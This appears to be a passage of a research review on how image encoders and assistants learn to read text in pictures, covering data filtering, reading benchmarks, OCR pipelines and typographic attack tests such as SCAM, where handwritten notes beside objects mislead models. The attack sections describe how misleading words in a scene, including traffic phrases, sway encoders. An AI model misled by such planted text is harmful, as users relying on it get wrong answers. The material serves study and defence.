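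A photograph of the right object was therefore about equally useful for training with or without letters on it. The harm came from pairs that had only text to go on. The mixture for this part included 90,000 pairs that could be matched only by reading, because otherwise using text would not have helped the encoder in training. The experiment supports keeping photographs with text for the sake of object recognition, though it is tiny by the standards of CLIP. None of the test pictures had misleading words on them, so it does not show how such photographs affect an encoder's resistance to attacks.

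### Keeping pictures that hold both

On this reasoning, throwing out every picture with text wastes good photographs. Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS, short for "Text Masking and Re-Scoring", to throw out only the pairs that depend on text. It works in four steps:

1. A detector finds the areas of text in each picture. It doesn't need to read them, which makes it about ten times cheaper than a program that does.
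2. The program paints over these areas with the average colour of the pixels around them.
3. CLIP scores the painted-over picture against the original caption.
4. The program drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. The encoder then trains on the other half, with the pictures in their original state.

A picture of a wine bottle still resembles the caption "vintage wine" after the word "vintage" is painted over, so the image-caption pair will probably stay in the training data. A book cover without its title is just a coloured rectangle that no longer resembles its caption, so that pair is removed.

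The team checked this on the 500 pairs they had sorted by hand. T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 pairs in which only the text matched the caption. It is meant to keep pairs in which both text and objects matched, but it kept only 46 of those 96. An older method, which drops any pair whose picture and caption share five characters in a row, kept 21. T-MARS also removed 76 of the 234 pictures that had no text, because they resembled their captions too little.

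T-MARS improved object recognition considerably. A ResNet-50 trained on the selected half of 64 million LAION pairs reached 32.5% on ImageNet, compared with 26.3% on the full set and 29.1% with the older method. The training budget was 64 million views, so the encoder went through the selected half twice. On DataComp's pool of 128 million raw pairs, T-MARS raised accuracy from 17.6% to 33.0%, compared with 27.3% for the plain CLIP filter.

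The 76 rejected pictures without text suggest that part of this gain has to do with weak captions in general. But the masking clearly matters, because on LAION the same selection without masking made the encoder slightly worse.

Maini and colleagues did not test whether words added to a picture could mislead the encoder. Their only test of reading used a set of photographed digits, and they report its result only as part of an average over a dozen tasks. T-MARS keeps many pictures whose captions repeat the text in them, and the encoder trains on those pictures with the text intact. An encoder trained this way would presumably still learn to read, though less well, and could still be misled by a written note on an apple. T-MARS is meant to improve object recognition with the same amount of computing, so its success is little evidence about whether an encoder should be able to read.

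### What the reading is worth in the same experiment

Only *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* measures performance both on tasks that need reading and on tasks that don't. For this part, the team switched from CLIP to BLIP, a model that can also write captions and answer questions. They trained it on different sets of three million image-caption pairs from LAION, with ten passes through each set, and then fine-tuned each version for each task. In the table, general questions and captions for everyday scenes need no reading, while the other two tasks do. The question columns give the percentage of correct answers. The caption columns give CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

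| Pictures in training | General questions | Questions about text | Everyday captions | Captions that need reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 71.1 | 15.4 | 115.6 | 53.7 |
| No text | 71.2 | 13.7 | 116.2 | 41.5 |
| Text, but none of it in the captions | 71.1 | 14.0 | 116.3 | 44.6 |
| Text in every picture | 68.9 | 19.1 | 108.9 | 92.1 |

Compared with training on random pictures, training only on pictures without text barely improved results on tasks that don't involve reading and worsened results on tasks that do by a fair amount. The largest drop was in finding the right picture for a caption that mentions text, where the success rate fell from 56.3% to 31.8%. The rate for everyday pictures rose from 48.9% to 50.0%. Training only on pictures with text greatly improved reading but made the model moderately worse at other tasks.

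More text in the training data helps only up to a point. When Lin's team selected the pairs most dominated by text, scores fell on both kinds of task, so a model needs ordinary pictures even to learn to read well. They conclude that the two kinds of data need careful mixing.

Models trained on pictures containing text, but with captions that left the text out, were hardly better at reading than models trained on pictures without text. To learn to read, a model evidently needs captions that repeat the text in the pictures. In principle, an encoder could therefore be kept from learning to read by removing that text from the captions, while keeping every picture.

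All the scores on questions about text are very low by current standards, and three million pairs is a small fraction of what encoders in actual use are trained on. The direction of the trade-off is believable, but its size could be quite different in a modern system. The experiment also included no attack words.

### A larger encoder without text

The same team also trained a CLIP model of more practical size on pictures without text. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* describes how they first removed every LAION-2B picture in which their program had found text. They then kept only the picture-caption pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and a good score from a program that rates how attractive a picture is. Removing near-duplicates left 107 million pairs.

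The resulting encoder had an average similarity of 0.163 between pictures of words and the words themselves, about half the figure for OpenAI's CLIP, so it had evidently learned much less about reading. It correctly named 52.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP (trained on 400 million image-text pairs) and 66.6% for OpenCLIP (trained on two billion). Over 38 tasks it averaged 44.3%, compared with 52.5% for OpenAI's CLIP and 56.5% for OpenCLIP.

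These figures don't show whether removing text lowered accuracy by ten points or whether the encoder did well for one trained on far less data than its rivals. The encoders differ in the number of training pictures as well as in their text, and the 107 million pairs also went through three further filters. Lin's encoder did better on ImageNet than one trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered DataComp pairs (45.9%), but any sensible filter might have achieved that. Isolating the effect of removing text would require a comparison, missing here, with an encoder trained on 107 million pairs that went through the same filters with their text left in. Lin's team did not try attack words on the encoder or give it documents to read, so its low similarity for pictures of words is the only direct measure of what the removal did.

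The Apple experiment gives the best evidence of these on attacks, because it holds the training budget fixed and includes a random set of equal size. Even there, the encoder's ability to read was not the only thing that changed, because training only on pictures without text also meant fewer examples of packaged goods, shopfronts and screens. ImageNet contains enough ordinary objects that this doesn't show in an average, but it could matter for sorting groceries.

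### What encoders do about text now

These experiments date from 2023 and 2024. The developers of the main encoders released since then have not adopted the filtering, and some have put more emphasis on reading text.

In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained Google's encoder on a collection of 10 billion pictures with 12 billion captions in 109 languages. They filtered the collection to reduce social biases, such as links between gender and occupation, but describe no step that removes text. They also added a second training task, in which a small network, discarded afterwards, has to write the caption from the encoder's patch vectors. If the caption includes the name on a shop sign, the encoder has to pass on the letters. They chose this task partly because earlier work had found that it improves OCR.

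The new encoder reads better. Tschannen and colleagues connected the old and new versions to the same small language model. With pictures 384 pixels wide, accuracy on questions about text in photographs rose from 69.7% to 74.0%, and the score for questions about documents rose from 62.7 to 65.9. Several things changed between the two versions, so the caption-writing task may account for only part of the improvement. The study did not test the encoder with attack words, so it cannot show whether better reading made the encoder easier to mislead.

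Meta changed how it selects data, but for reasons unrelated to text in images. Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) starts with a list of concepts taken mainly from Wikipedia and keeps an image-caption pair if the caption mentions one of them. It then limits the number of pairs for the most common concepts, so that a common one such as cats does not crowd out a rarer one such as Taipei 101. The project's slides, *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025), stress that the method does not use an existing model as a filter, unlike LAION.

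This breaks the feedback loop, since no encoder biased toward text selects the pairs. It does not address repeated text, because the program checks only captions, and a book cover whose title mentions an elephant passes as easily as a photograph of an elephant. Meta FAIR reports no results for reading or for attack words.

Models are also still used to select training data. For its two smallest sizes, Google's team used a larger SigLIP 2 model as a teacher during a last stage of training. The teacher and the small encoder both score a large batch of image-text pairs, and the small encoder trains on the half from which it seems able to learn most. A pair that the teacher can match by reading and the small encoder cannot would be likely to be picked. It is not known whether such pairs are in fact picked more often, but the risk is similar to that of LAION's filter.

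The argument that removing text improves object recognition has since weakened. Apple's large filtered encoder reached 76.3% on ImageNet. Without removing text, SigLIP 2 reaches 82.5% at a similar size and Meta's model reaches 81.3% at a larger size. Both had more data and longer training (40 billion image-text pairs for SigLIP 2 and 29 billion for Meta's model, counting repeats), so their results don't rule out that filtering would help them. But filtering gave Apple's larger encoder almost no gain on clean images. It still made that encoder more resistant to attack words, a benefit that the SigLIP 2 and Meta teams didn't measure.

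Another change is recaptioning, in which a vision-language model writes new captions for web pictures to replace or supplement the noisy originals. Maini and colleagues compared T-MARS with an early dataset recaptioned with BLIP. The two did about equally well on average, and T-MARS was two points better on ImageNet, but they did not compare the two on reading or attacks.

Recaptioning could either increase or reduce how much an encoder learns to read. If the new caption for the photograph of Rosie's is "a small bakery with bread in the window", the letters over the door no longer help the encoder match the photograph to its caption, and the results with BLIP suggest that it will learn little about reading from that pair. If the new caption is "a small bakery with a sign that reads Rosie's Bakery", training rewards reading at least as much as before. That caption also identifies the words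 as writing on a sign, so training on many captions like it would encourage the encoder to represent an apple with a note reading "iPod" differently from an iPod.

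## What reading is worth: documents, signs and assistants

An encoder reads less well when text is removed from its training data, and how much that matters depends on what people use it for. Radford and colleagues tested the first CLIP on several tasks that require reading, and it did best with printed words. When they turned sentences from film reviews into pictures, a simple classifier using CLIP's embeddings told favourable reviews from unfavourable ones about 80% of the time, about as well as older methods that received the sentences as text. CLIP also came close to the best systems of 2021 at detecting hateful memes, where the offence often lies in the combination of words and picture. It did badly with numbers, correctly naming 88% of handwritten digits, fewer than a basic statistical classifier that works on raw pixels. Its training pictures contained almost nothing that looked like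 those digits.

These tests score the encoder by itself. Inside an assistant, the language model can make up for a weak encoder by guessing, or fail to use what a good one provides. Researchers therefore build assistants that differ only in their encoder to measure how much the encoder's reading ability helps.

### Assistants that differ only in the encoder

The cleanest of these comparisons comes from Stanford, where Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Data or Language Supervision*) trained one encoder with CLIP's method and another with DINO, which uses no captions and teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. Both encoders had the same Base-size design and were trained on the same 10 million web pictures for 20 passes. With a simple classifier on top, they recognized objects about equally well, with the CLIP encoder scoring 65.8% on ImageNet and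 the DINO encoder 66.4%.

The team then put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5, trained the two assistants in the same way, and gave them multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets.

| Kind of question | Assistant with CLIP | Assistant with DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Text in photographs and on book covers | 47.5% | 40.0% |
| General questions about pictures | 46.2% | 46.0% |
| Reasoning | 41.2% | 41.5% |
| Documents and charts | 33.2% | 33.1% |

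In this test the captions improved reading and hardly anything else. The tie on documents and charts probably means that neither assistant could read them. Both encoders worked on pictures 224 pixels wide, and a printed page shrunk to that width is too blurred to read. A score of 33% is also not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Among encoders released for general use, the gap is wider. Yang and colleagues kept the encoder frozen in all 210 of their assistants and trained only the other parts. The table shows some of their results with a small Qwen2.5 language model. The last column is from a test of whether the assistant can tell if a named object is in the picture.

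| Encoder | Captions in training | Text in photographs | Documents | Object present or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, pictures 512 pixels wide | Yes | 47.8 | 26.2 | 84.9 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, Large | Yes | 32.6 | 14.2 | 89.2 |
| MetaCLIP, Base, 16-pixel patches | Yes | 25.1 | 11.8 | 79.0 |
| MetaCLIP, Base, 32-pixel patches | Yes | 10.8 | 7.8 | 75.3 |
| DINOv2, largest size | No | 10.7 | 7.8 | 88.8 |
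| Pixio, Large | No | 11.2 | 8.3 | 90.1 |

DINOv2 and Pixio, which learned from pictures alone, are as good as CLIP at telling whether an object is present, but assistants built on them correctly answer only about a third as many questions about text. Even the smallest DINOv2 encoder scored 9.9 on those questions, so the language model can probably score about 10 by guessing from the question alone.

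The two MetaCLIP encoders were trained on the same captioned pictures, but the one with coarse patches reads no better than an encoder trained without captions. Training on captions can teach an encoder to read, but only if its patches are small enough to tell letters apart. Larger pictures also help. One SigLIP 2 design scored 37.8 on text in photographs at a width of 256 pixels, 45.3 at 384 and 47.8 at 512.

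### Learning to read without captions

DINOv2 also differs from CLIP in its training pictures, which resembled ImageNet's and probably contained much less text than ordinary web pictures. Its poor reading could therefore come from the lack of captions or from the shortage of text in the pictures.

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations. They trained encoders on two billion web pictures from the MetaCLIP collection, some with captions, using CLIP's method, and others without captions, using DINOv2's. They also used a small vision-language model to pick out the half of the pictures that contained any text, and the 1.3% that showed charts, tables or documents. Every encoder in the table had two billion parameters and saw two billion pictures in training, counting repeats. Each score is an average over four benchmarks.

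| Training | Text and charts | General questions | Questions about visual detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all pictures | 36.1 | 72.2 | 55.0 |
| No captions, all pictures | 26.8 | 72.8 | 56.4 |
| No captions, only pictures with text | 33.2 | 73.0 | 55.6 |
| No captions, only charts, tables and documents | 40.4 | 70.7 | 56.2 |

When trained on the same pictures, an encoder that also had captions scored about nine points higher on text and charts than one that didn't. Training the caption-free encoder on more pictures containing text closed most of that gap, and training it on charts and documents put it ahead. So an encoder can learn to read from pictures alone if enough of them contain text. The encoder trained on charts and documents lost only about two points on general questions, even though it had seen almost no ordinary photographs.

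The largest gain was on charts, where the score rose from 23.3 to 47.5. On text in photographs, the caption-free encoder was never far behind CLIP, scoring 49.2 with all pictures against CLIP's 52.6. On OCRBench, which tests text recognition more directly, even the encoder trained on documents scored 29.4, below CLIP's 32.9.

When nobody selects the training pictures for their text, encoders trained with captions seem to need fewer parameters to read equally well. The best caption-free encoder that Fan and colleagues trained on the full collection at this picture size had seven billion parameters and eight billion training views, and it scored 39.4 on text and charts. A SigLIP 2 encoder with about 400 million parameters scored 42.1, though it was trained on over five times as many pictures.

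This qualifies a result from the filtering experiments, in which BLIP hardly learned to read when its captions left out the text in the pictures. DINOv2's training method, unlike CLIP's or BLIP's, rewards anything that helps match two views of the same picture, and lettering that appears in both views presumably helps.

An encoder trained without captions might also be harder to fool. Captions teach CLIP to place the word "iPod" near the device. Without that training, an encoder could pass on the letters and leave the language model to interpret them. However, Fan's team did not test attack words. They also found that as their encoders trained on more pictures, the relations among the pictures' embeddings grew more like the relations among their captions in a language model, so some link between words and things may form anyway.

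### From signs to whole pages

CLIP's accidental ability to read helps with a shop sign but is little use for a page of print. In *MonkeyOCRv2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) paired frozen encoders with the same small language model and tested them on eight benchmarks of documents, tables and charts. CLIP averaged 16.0, and DINOv3, which is trained without captions, averaged 16.1. SAM, which is also trained without captions, to outline objects, averaged 25.2, about the same as SigLIP 2 (24.9). OpenVision, whose training includes writing captions as well as matching them to images, averaged 44.0.

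The team's own encoder scored 57.2. The team trained it to transcribe text and reconstruct pixels from 113 million images of documents and parts of documents in 17 languages. Reconstructing the pixels keeps the encoder from dropping strokes it could guess from context. In a smaller version, adding this task, with extra weight on edges, raised the average score from 50.7 to 55.9. It also nearly halved the difference in accuracy between sensible and scrambled text at low resolution.

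The encoders in this comparison used different picture sizes and numbers of visual tokens, so some of the differences come from resolution. But the large differences are hard to explain by resolution alone. These differences suggest that an encoder trained to match pictures to one-line captions learns to pick up a few prominent words, because the task requires no more, and that it needs training on pages of text to read a full page.

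Smaller changes to general-purpose encoders can also raise document scores. *SigLIP-HD by Fine-to-Coarse Supervision* (2026) reports that a retrained SigLIP 2 raised an assistant's accuracy on document questions from 56.0% to 59.6%, and on chart questions from 61.6% to 65.2%. In *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), replacing CLIP with the RICE-ViT encoder added 6.3 points on infographics and 5.0 on OCRBench.

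### How well assistants read now

On clean documents, the best systems have little room left to improve. OmniDocBench tests how well systems convert Chinese and English documents into structured text. *MonkeyOCRv2* lists OmniDocBench scores of 96.3 for the specialised reader PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, 92.9 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 86.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Photographed pages are harder to read than digital ones. On MDPBench, which covers both kinds in 17 languages, GPT-5.2 scored 85.6 on digital pages and 63.0 on photographed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 85.0 to 69.3, while Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 90.4 to 85.1. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, nearly perfect on the other benchmark, scored 72.6 on photographed pages. All of these models now have newer versions, but the gap between digital and photographed pages is wide enough that a single score for "document reading" means little.

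These benchmarks reward reading and contain no text that the assistant should ignore. Measuring whether it can do both takes a different kind of test, such as RIO-Bench, where a model must read text and ignore text in the same scene.

### Reading a page and reasoning about it

An assistant may transcribe a page correctly and still answer questions about it less well than if it had received the same words as text. Clavié and Brand (2025), in *ReadBench*, measured this by turning existing text-only tests into pictures. They left the instructions and questions as text. The pictures, set in 12-point Arial on A4 pages, contained the answer options for hard multiple-choice questions and the whole passage, up to about 12 pages, for questions about long passages.

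On inputs of at most one page, the nine models tested lost between 1.5% and 6.6% on average. Losses were larger on longer inputs. On two to three pages, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 31%, and GPT-4o, the steadiest of the well-known models, lost about 9%. The models failed on different questions, and only 3.1% of the questions caused trouble for more than five models, so the difficulty does not come from particular pages.

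The models in ReadBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the gap has persisted. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) traces most of the loss to reasoning, because models are much less likely to work through a problem step by step when it arrives as a picture. Training a model on its own step-by-step answers to the text version, paired with the picture version, closed the gap without changing the architecture. On natural document images the gap was much smaller to begin with, and some models did better with the picture than with the text.

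*VISTA-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern. When its questions were shown as pictures of text, one model, Ovis2.5-9B, lost 1.0 point on perception, 9.4 on reasoning and 15.7 on knowledge. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) separated reading a problem from solving it by giving models mathematics problems as text, as pictures, and as text extracted from the pictures. Every model did worse with the pictures, although the extracted text showed that it could read the problem.

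This is mostly good news for deciding what an encoder should keep, because the letters reach the language model and a little training can fix the failures that occur afterwards.

### Blur, misspellings and unusual lettering

Real pictures are often blurred or distorted. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, took 812 questions that require both reading and reasoning and altered the pictures in five ways, each at three strengths: two kinds of blur, a wavy distortion, a shift between the colour channels, and artificial snow. They compared each model's accuracy on clean pictures with its accuracy under the alteration that lowered it most.

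In the worst case, models kept an average of 83% of their clean accuracy on documents, receipts, street scenes and similar images. They kept 68% on charts, tables and geometry diagrams, where a shifted colour or a displaced line can change the answer even if every word stays legible. Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode kept the most on documents, at 93%, and kept 87% on charts. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking kept only 62% on charts, even though it had the highest clean accuracy there.

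Models sometimes transcribe a likely word instead of the one on the page, and this error is harder to notice than a failure to read. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues at Amazon altered words in 1,706 documents and asked models to transcribe the pages. In one version they replaced letters with similar-looking ones, so that "standard" became "stsnbard". On scientific papers, this lowered the word-level score of Qwen3-VL-235B by 12.4 points, from 92.6 to about 80. About one word in eight had been altered, which suggests that the model got most of the altered words wrong. In 80% of its errors on altered words, it wrote the original word, which was nowhere on the page.

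Tesseract, a traditional OCR program that works character by character, lost 0.2 points. It started lower, at 89.0, but clearly beat the much larger model on the misspelled pages. Assistants specialised in OCR fell in between, and the best of them lost less than two points. Silently correcting misspellings is harmless when someone wants the gist of a letter, but it can do real damage in a contract, or in a medical record where the spelling of a drug's name matters.

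Assistants also miss much of how text looks. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models four-option questions about the font, size, style and colour of printed sentences. Thirteen models named the colour correctly at least 89% of the time. On style, meaning regular, bold, italic or both, the best model scored 33.6%, where guessing would score 25%. Most models answered "regular" whatever the sentence looked like. Fine-tuning one model on 3,000 synthetic examples improved its answers considerably on size and font but barely on style.

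An assistant can use the look of lettering as one clue to who put it there, and so to how much weight to give the words. If the model detects a word but loses its appearance, the assistant has less evidence for telling a manufacturer's logo from a note.

Models can also miss text that has other text printed over it. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues printed one phrase in thin outlines over another in soft shading. People read the shaded phrase in 96.3% of the full-size pictures. Six recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly read the outlined phrase well but got the shaded one right at most 1% of the time, even when told where to look. When the team shrank the pictures to 64 pixels, the outlines vanished and the models read the shaded phrase almost perfectly. The models can therefore read the shaded text, but the sharp lettering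 on top interferes. Stamps and watermarks on real documents overlap in a similar way, though nobody has yet run this test on them.

### Pictures as a compact form of text

One recent use of image encoders depends entirely on their ability to read. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) proposes giving a language model pictures of pages instead of their text, because a picture can take fewer tokens and the model's work grows with the number of tokens it receives. If an encoder can turn a page of 1,000 text tokens into 100 visual tokens, the model can hold ten such pages in the space one would take as text.

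DeepSeek-OCR recovered about 97% of the text at compression ratios below ten, and about 60% at a ratio of 20. On the example page, 97% accuracy leaves about 30 wrong tokens. That is acceptable for remembering roughly what a conversation was about, but too many for a set of accounts. Silent correction makes these errors worse, because the wrong tokens may well form plausible words.

*FICO-BENCH* tested 14 models on documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens rendered at various densities and resolutions. Performance dropped sharply as the text became denser or the resolution lower. It dropped less on questions about the content than on exact transcription, since models can still get the gist of a text when they can no longer make out the details.

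Clavié and Brand seem to have found the opposite, but they tested only text that was large enough to read. In *TIL* (2025), their plain-language account of ReadBench, they report that Gemini 2.0 Flash performed about the same at 72 pixels per inch as at 300. A line of 12-point type is a sixth of an inch high, which is 12 pixels at the lower setting and 50 at the higher one. Twelve pixels are enough to make out letters, whereas compression pushes text towards the limit of legibility.

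An encoder that could not read would end this application, since the text exists for the model only as a picture.

### Leaving the text to a separate program

The main objection to this evidence is that an OCR program could read the text instead, leaving the image encoder to handle everything else. Cao and colleagues suggested this for their text-filtered encoder.

A dedicated text reader has advantages. A program like Tesseract copies what is on the page, including misspellings. Its output is also marked as writing, so a language model would be told separately that there is an apple and that a note reads "iPod". A dedicated reader can also be small. On MDPBench's photographed pages, the smaller of the two document readers in *MonkeyOCRv2* scored 80.7 with 0.6 billion parameters, while the general assistant Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.0. That reader also keeps much of the layout, because it first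 marks out the headings, paragraphs and tables in reading order and then transcribes each one.

Cheng and colleagues measured what can be lost when the work is divided this way. They ran PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a specialised text-reading model, on their pictures and gave only its output to a language model. They then compared the language model's answers with those it gave when it received the pictures.

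| Language model | What it received | Documents and scenes | Charts, tables, geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | Picture | 79.1% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | OCR text | 65.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Picture | 60.6% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | OCR text | 52.9% | 26.4% |

The transcript cost Gemini 14 points on documents and 21 on charts. It was also more fragile. In the worst case of blur or distortion, Gemini kept 80% of its clean accuracy on documents when it worked from the transcript, and 93% when it worked from the picture. A model with the picture can use context to recover a smudged word, while a model with only the transcript inherits the OCR program's mistake. (The same use of context produces the silent corrections.)

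These figures overstate how much the actual proposal would hurt performance. The language model in this experiment received no picture, so it also lost the colours of the bars in a chart and the shape of a triangle, which an encoder that cannot read would still have supplied. The experiment also used only one OCR program.

Some questions about road signs would remain difficult. Suppose a dashboard photograph shows three lanes, with an "Exit only" sign over the right-hand lane and a "City centre" sign over the other two. A white van is in the right-hand lane, and the user asks whether it can carry on to the city centre. The answer is no, but working that out requires knowing what each sign says, which lanes it applies to, and which lane the van is in.

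An encoder that cannot read represents the van, the lanes and two rectangular signs, but its output would be the same if the signs swapped places. A plain transcript contains the words "City centre" and "Exit only" but does not show which lane the van is in. Combining the two does not help, because neither shows which phrase belongs to which lane.

Most OCR programs can also report where each phrase is. Suppose "Exit only" is centred 75% of the way across the picture, "City centre" at 40%, and the van, some way ahead, at 56%. The van is slightly closer to "City centre", so matching by horizontal position gives the wrong answer. Because the lanes converge towards the horizon, the system has to follow the right-hand lane from the van to the sign above that lane. A language model with the coordinates and a good enough description of the road could do this, but it would have to reconstruct a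 connection that is already visible in the picture. An encoder that reads can pass on the words together with their place in the scene.

How well an OCR program reads handwriting depends on its own image encoder. When *MonkeyOCRv2* replaced the encoder in a small program for reading formulas, the share of handwritten formulas the program transcribed exactly rose by 7.6 points on one benchmark. Modern OCR programs are often vision-language models. HunyuanOCR's encoder started as a SigLIP 2, and PaddleOCR-VL's came from a general assistant. Using a separate OCR program of this kind moves the reading from one encoder to another, and the system has to run both.

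That arrangement can still be sensible. A company that digitises old records has good reason to use a literal transcriber. A general assistant could get some of the same benefit more simply by transcribing the picture first and then reasoning from its own transcript. The control in *Seeing Isn't Enough* suggests this would work, but it requires an encoder that can read. None of these studies directly tested the strongest version of the proposal, an assistant that combines a transcript, the positions of the words and an encoder unable to read.

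## Attack tests on encoders, assistants and robots

An encoder that reads can give the wrong answer when a word in the picture doesn't match the object beside it. Goh's team chose their attack words because they worked, so their results are little help in estimating how often one handwritten note in an ordinary room would change a model's answer. Researchers have since photographed objects with real notes beside them and tested about a hundred encoders on the pictures. They have also run similar tests on assistants and on a simulated robot.

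### Photographs with real notes

In four public test sets, the misleading text was physically present when somebody took the photograph.

| Test set | Photographs | Kinds of object | Attack words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangling (2022) | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| PAINT (2022) | 110 | 89 | 87 |
| RTA-100 (2023) | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAM (2026) | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |

Materzyńska and colleagues made the first set, which is named after their paper. Ilharco and colleagues collected PAINT, and Azuma and Matsui collected RTA-100, each while working on a defence. Most other studies use a program to write the word onto an existing photograph. This is easy and lets researchers change one thing at a time, such as the size of the letters, but the result may not look much like a real note.

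The two oldest sets are small. Disentangling used eight attack words, and because words differ a great deal in strength, another eight might have given quite different scores. PAINT has 110 photographs, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Two measures describe the outcome of such a test:

$$\text{object accuracy} = \frac{\text{attacked pictures in which the model names the object}}{\text{all attacked pictures}}$$

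$$\text{attack-word share} = \frac{\text{attacked pictures in which the model names the attack word}}{\text{all attacked pictures}}$$

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls the second measure the text confusion rate. The two measures add up to 100% only if the model has to choose between the object and the attack word. With a longer list of labels, it can also pick something else. The smallest encoder tested named the object in 56.3% of the RTA-100 photographs and the attack word in 30.8%, so it chose some other label in the remaining 12.9%.

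The number of labels also changes what counts as a bad score. Guessing between two labels gets half the answers right, so an object accuracy of 35% means the word is influencing the answer.

### SCAM

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest of the four sets. Nine people used their own phones to photograph objects in homes, shops and streets. They placed a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten English word or phrase next to each object. Some of the words would matter in traffic, such as "pedestrian" or "no left turn".

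The team then made two more versions of each photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In the other, they typed the same word onto the blank note in a standard font. The three versions show the same object from the same angle, so any difference in a model's answers comes from the writing.

In one test, 99 encoders had to choose between the name of a photographed object and the attack word written on a note beside it. Most encoders named the object correctly in 97% to 99% of the photographs with blank notes. Handwritten attack words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and typed ones lowered it by 36. Larger notes lowered accuracy more than small ones.

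The average hides a wide range:

| Encoder | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, Large, pictures 336 pixels wide | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| OpenCLIP, Base, trained on LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP, Base | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| CLIP, Base, trained on only 128 million pairs | 88.1% | 89.8% | 90.7% |

The last row shows why the average somewhat understates the effect of the notes. Thirteen of the 99 encoders saw at most 128 million pairs in training. The full results from Westerhoff and colleagues show that the notes had almost no effect on any of these 13, probably because these encoders had learned too little to read the notes. They were also much worse at naming objects, and few people would choose to use one. Without them, the average fall is about 30 points.

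Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a reliable substitute for handwriting, which would support the many studies that add text by computer. For encoders, typed words mislead them on nearly all the photographs where handwriting does, but digital tests exaggerate how often a real note would work. Among encoders with at least 90% accuracy on blank notes, handwriting misled the average one on 359 photographs. Typed words misled it on 495, including 341 of those 359.

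The results for handwritten and typed text matched less closely for assistants. Handwriting misled the average assistant on 325 photographs and typing on 297, but only 201 photographs were in both groups. A digital test can therefore estimate an assistant's overall error rate fairly well, but it predicts poorly which real scenes will mislead the assistant.

### What makes an encoder easy to mislead

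SCAM tests several encoders that differ mainly in their training data. Comparing them helps to show whether choosing the data by CLIP score, as LAION's builders did, makes an encoder easier to mislead. Versions of the same Base-size encoder were trained on one pool of image-text pairs from the web, filtered in different ways. Each version was trained on about a billion pairs, counting repeats.

| How the pairs were chosen | Blank note | Handwritten word |
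|---|---|---|
| Caption related to an ImageNet category | 98.4% | 91.8% |
| Picture similar to ImageNet pictures | 98.5% | 91.0% |
| No filter | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Rules modelled on LAION's | 97.6% | 79.2% |
| Highest CLIP scores | 98.5% | 71.2% |

Choosing training pairs by CLIP score increased the accuracy lost under attack from nine points to 27. A Large encoder trained on a bigger pool, for about 13 billion pairs, showed a similar effect. Its accuracy under attack was 74.7% without a filter and 57.6% with the CLIP filter. This is the best evidence so far that a model that can read text in images can pass on its vulnerability through the data it selects. Part of the effect may come from better training in general, since Maini and colleagues found that a CLIP filter also improves object recognition on raw web pairs. With the LAION-style rules, the Large encoder scored 74.9%, about the same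 as without a filter, so the result depends on how strict the filter is or on other details of the training.

The unfiltered encoder's result in this comparison also casts doubt on an earlier measurement. Lin's team found that an encoder trained on the unfiltered DataComp pool, apparently the same one, gave pictures of single words a higher similarity to those words than OpenAI's CLIP did. That suggests it should be easier to mislead than CLIP. Yet a handwritten note lowers its accuracy by nine points, while the accuracy of OpenAI's Base encoder with the same patch size falls from 97.6% to 39.7%. Similarity scores from different encoders may not be on the same scale. How well an encoder recognizes a word on a plain background may also be a poor predictor of how much weight it gives the word beside an object.

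Encoders of the same size and training data also lose more accuracy under attack with 16-pixel patches than with 32-pixel ones, presumably because smaller patches let them make out the letters better. For MetaCLIP's encoders trained on the full collection, object accuracy under attack is 60.8% with 16-pixel patches and 79.9% with 32-pixel ones. An encoder with 32-pixel patches reads too poorly to be useful to an assistant, but a handwritten note, which usually has much larger letters than a document, still lowers its accuracy by nearly 20 points.

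Better reading does not necessarily bring more errors. SigLIP's Base encoder is slightly harder to mislead with larger pictures, and its score rises from 81.4% at a width of 224 pixels to 85.7% at 512. Larger pictures considerably improved reading in its successor, SigLIP 2. At a width of 256 pixels, a multilingual version of SigLIP scores 89.7%, compared with 81.0% for the ordinary version. SigLIP also did better than CLIP when both learned from the same captions, averaging 75.8% against 69.0%, although each average covers only two encoders. Westerhoff and colleagues do not explain SigLIP's advantage.

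### Larger encoders are not reliably safer

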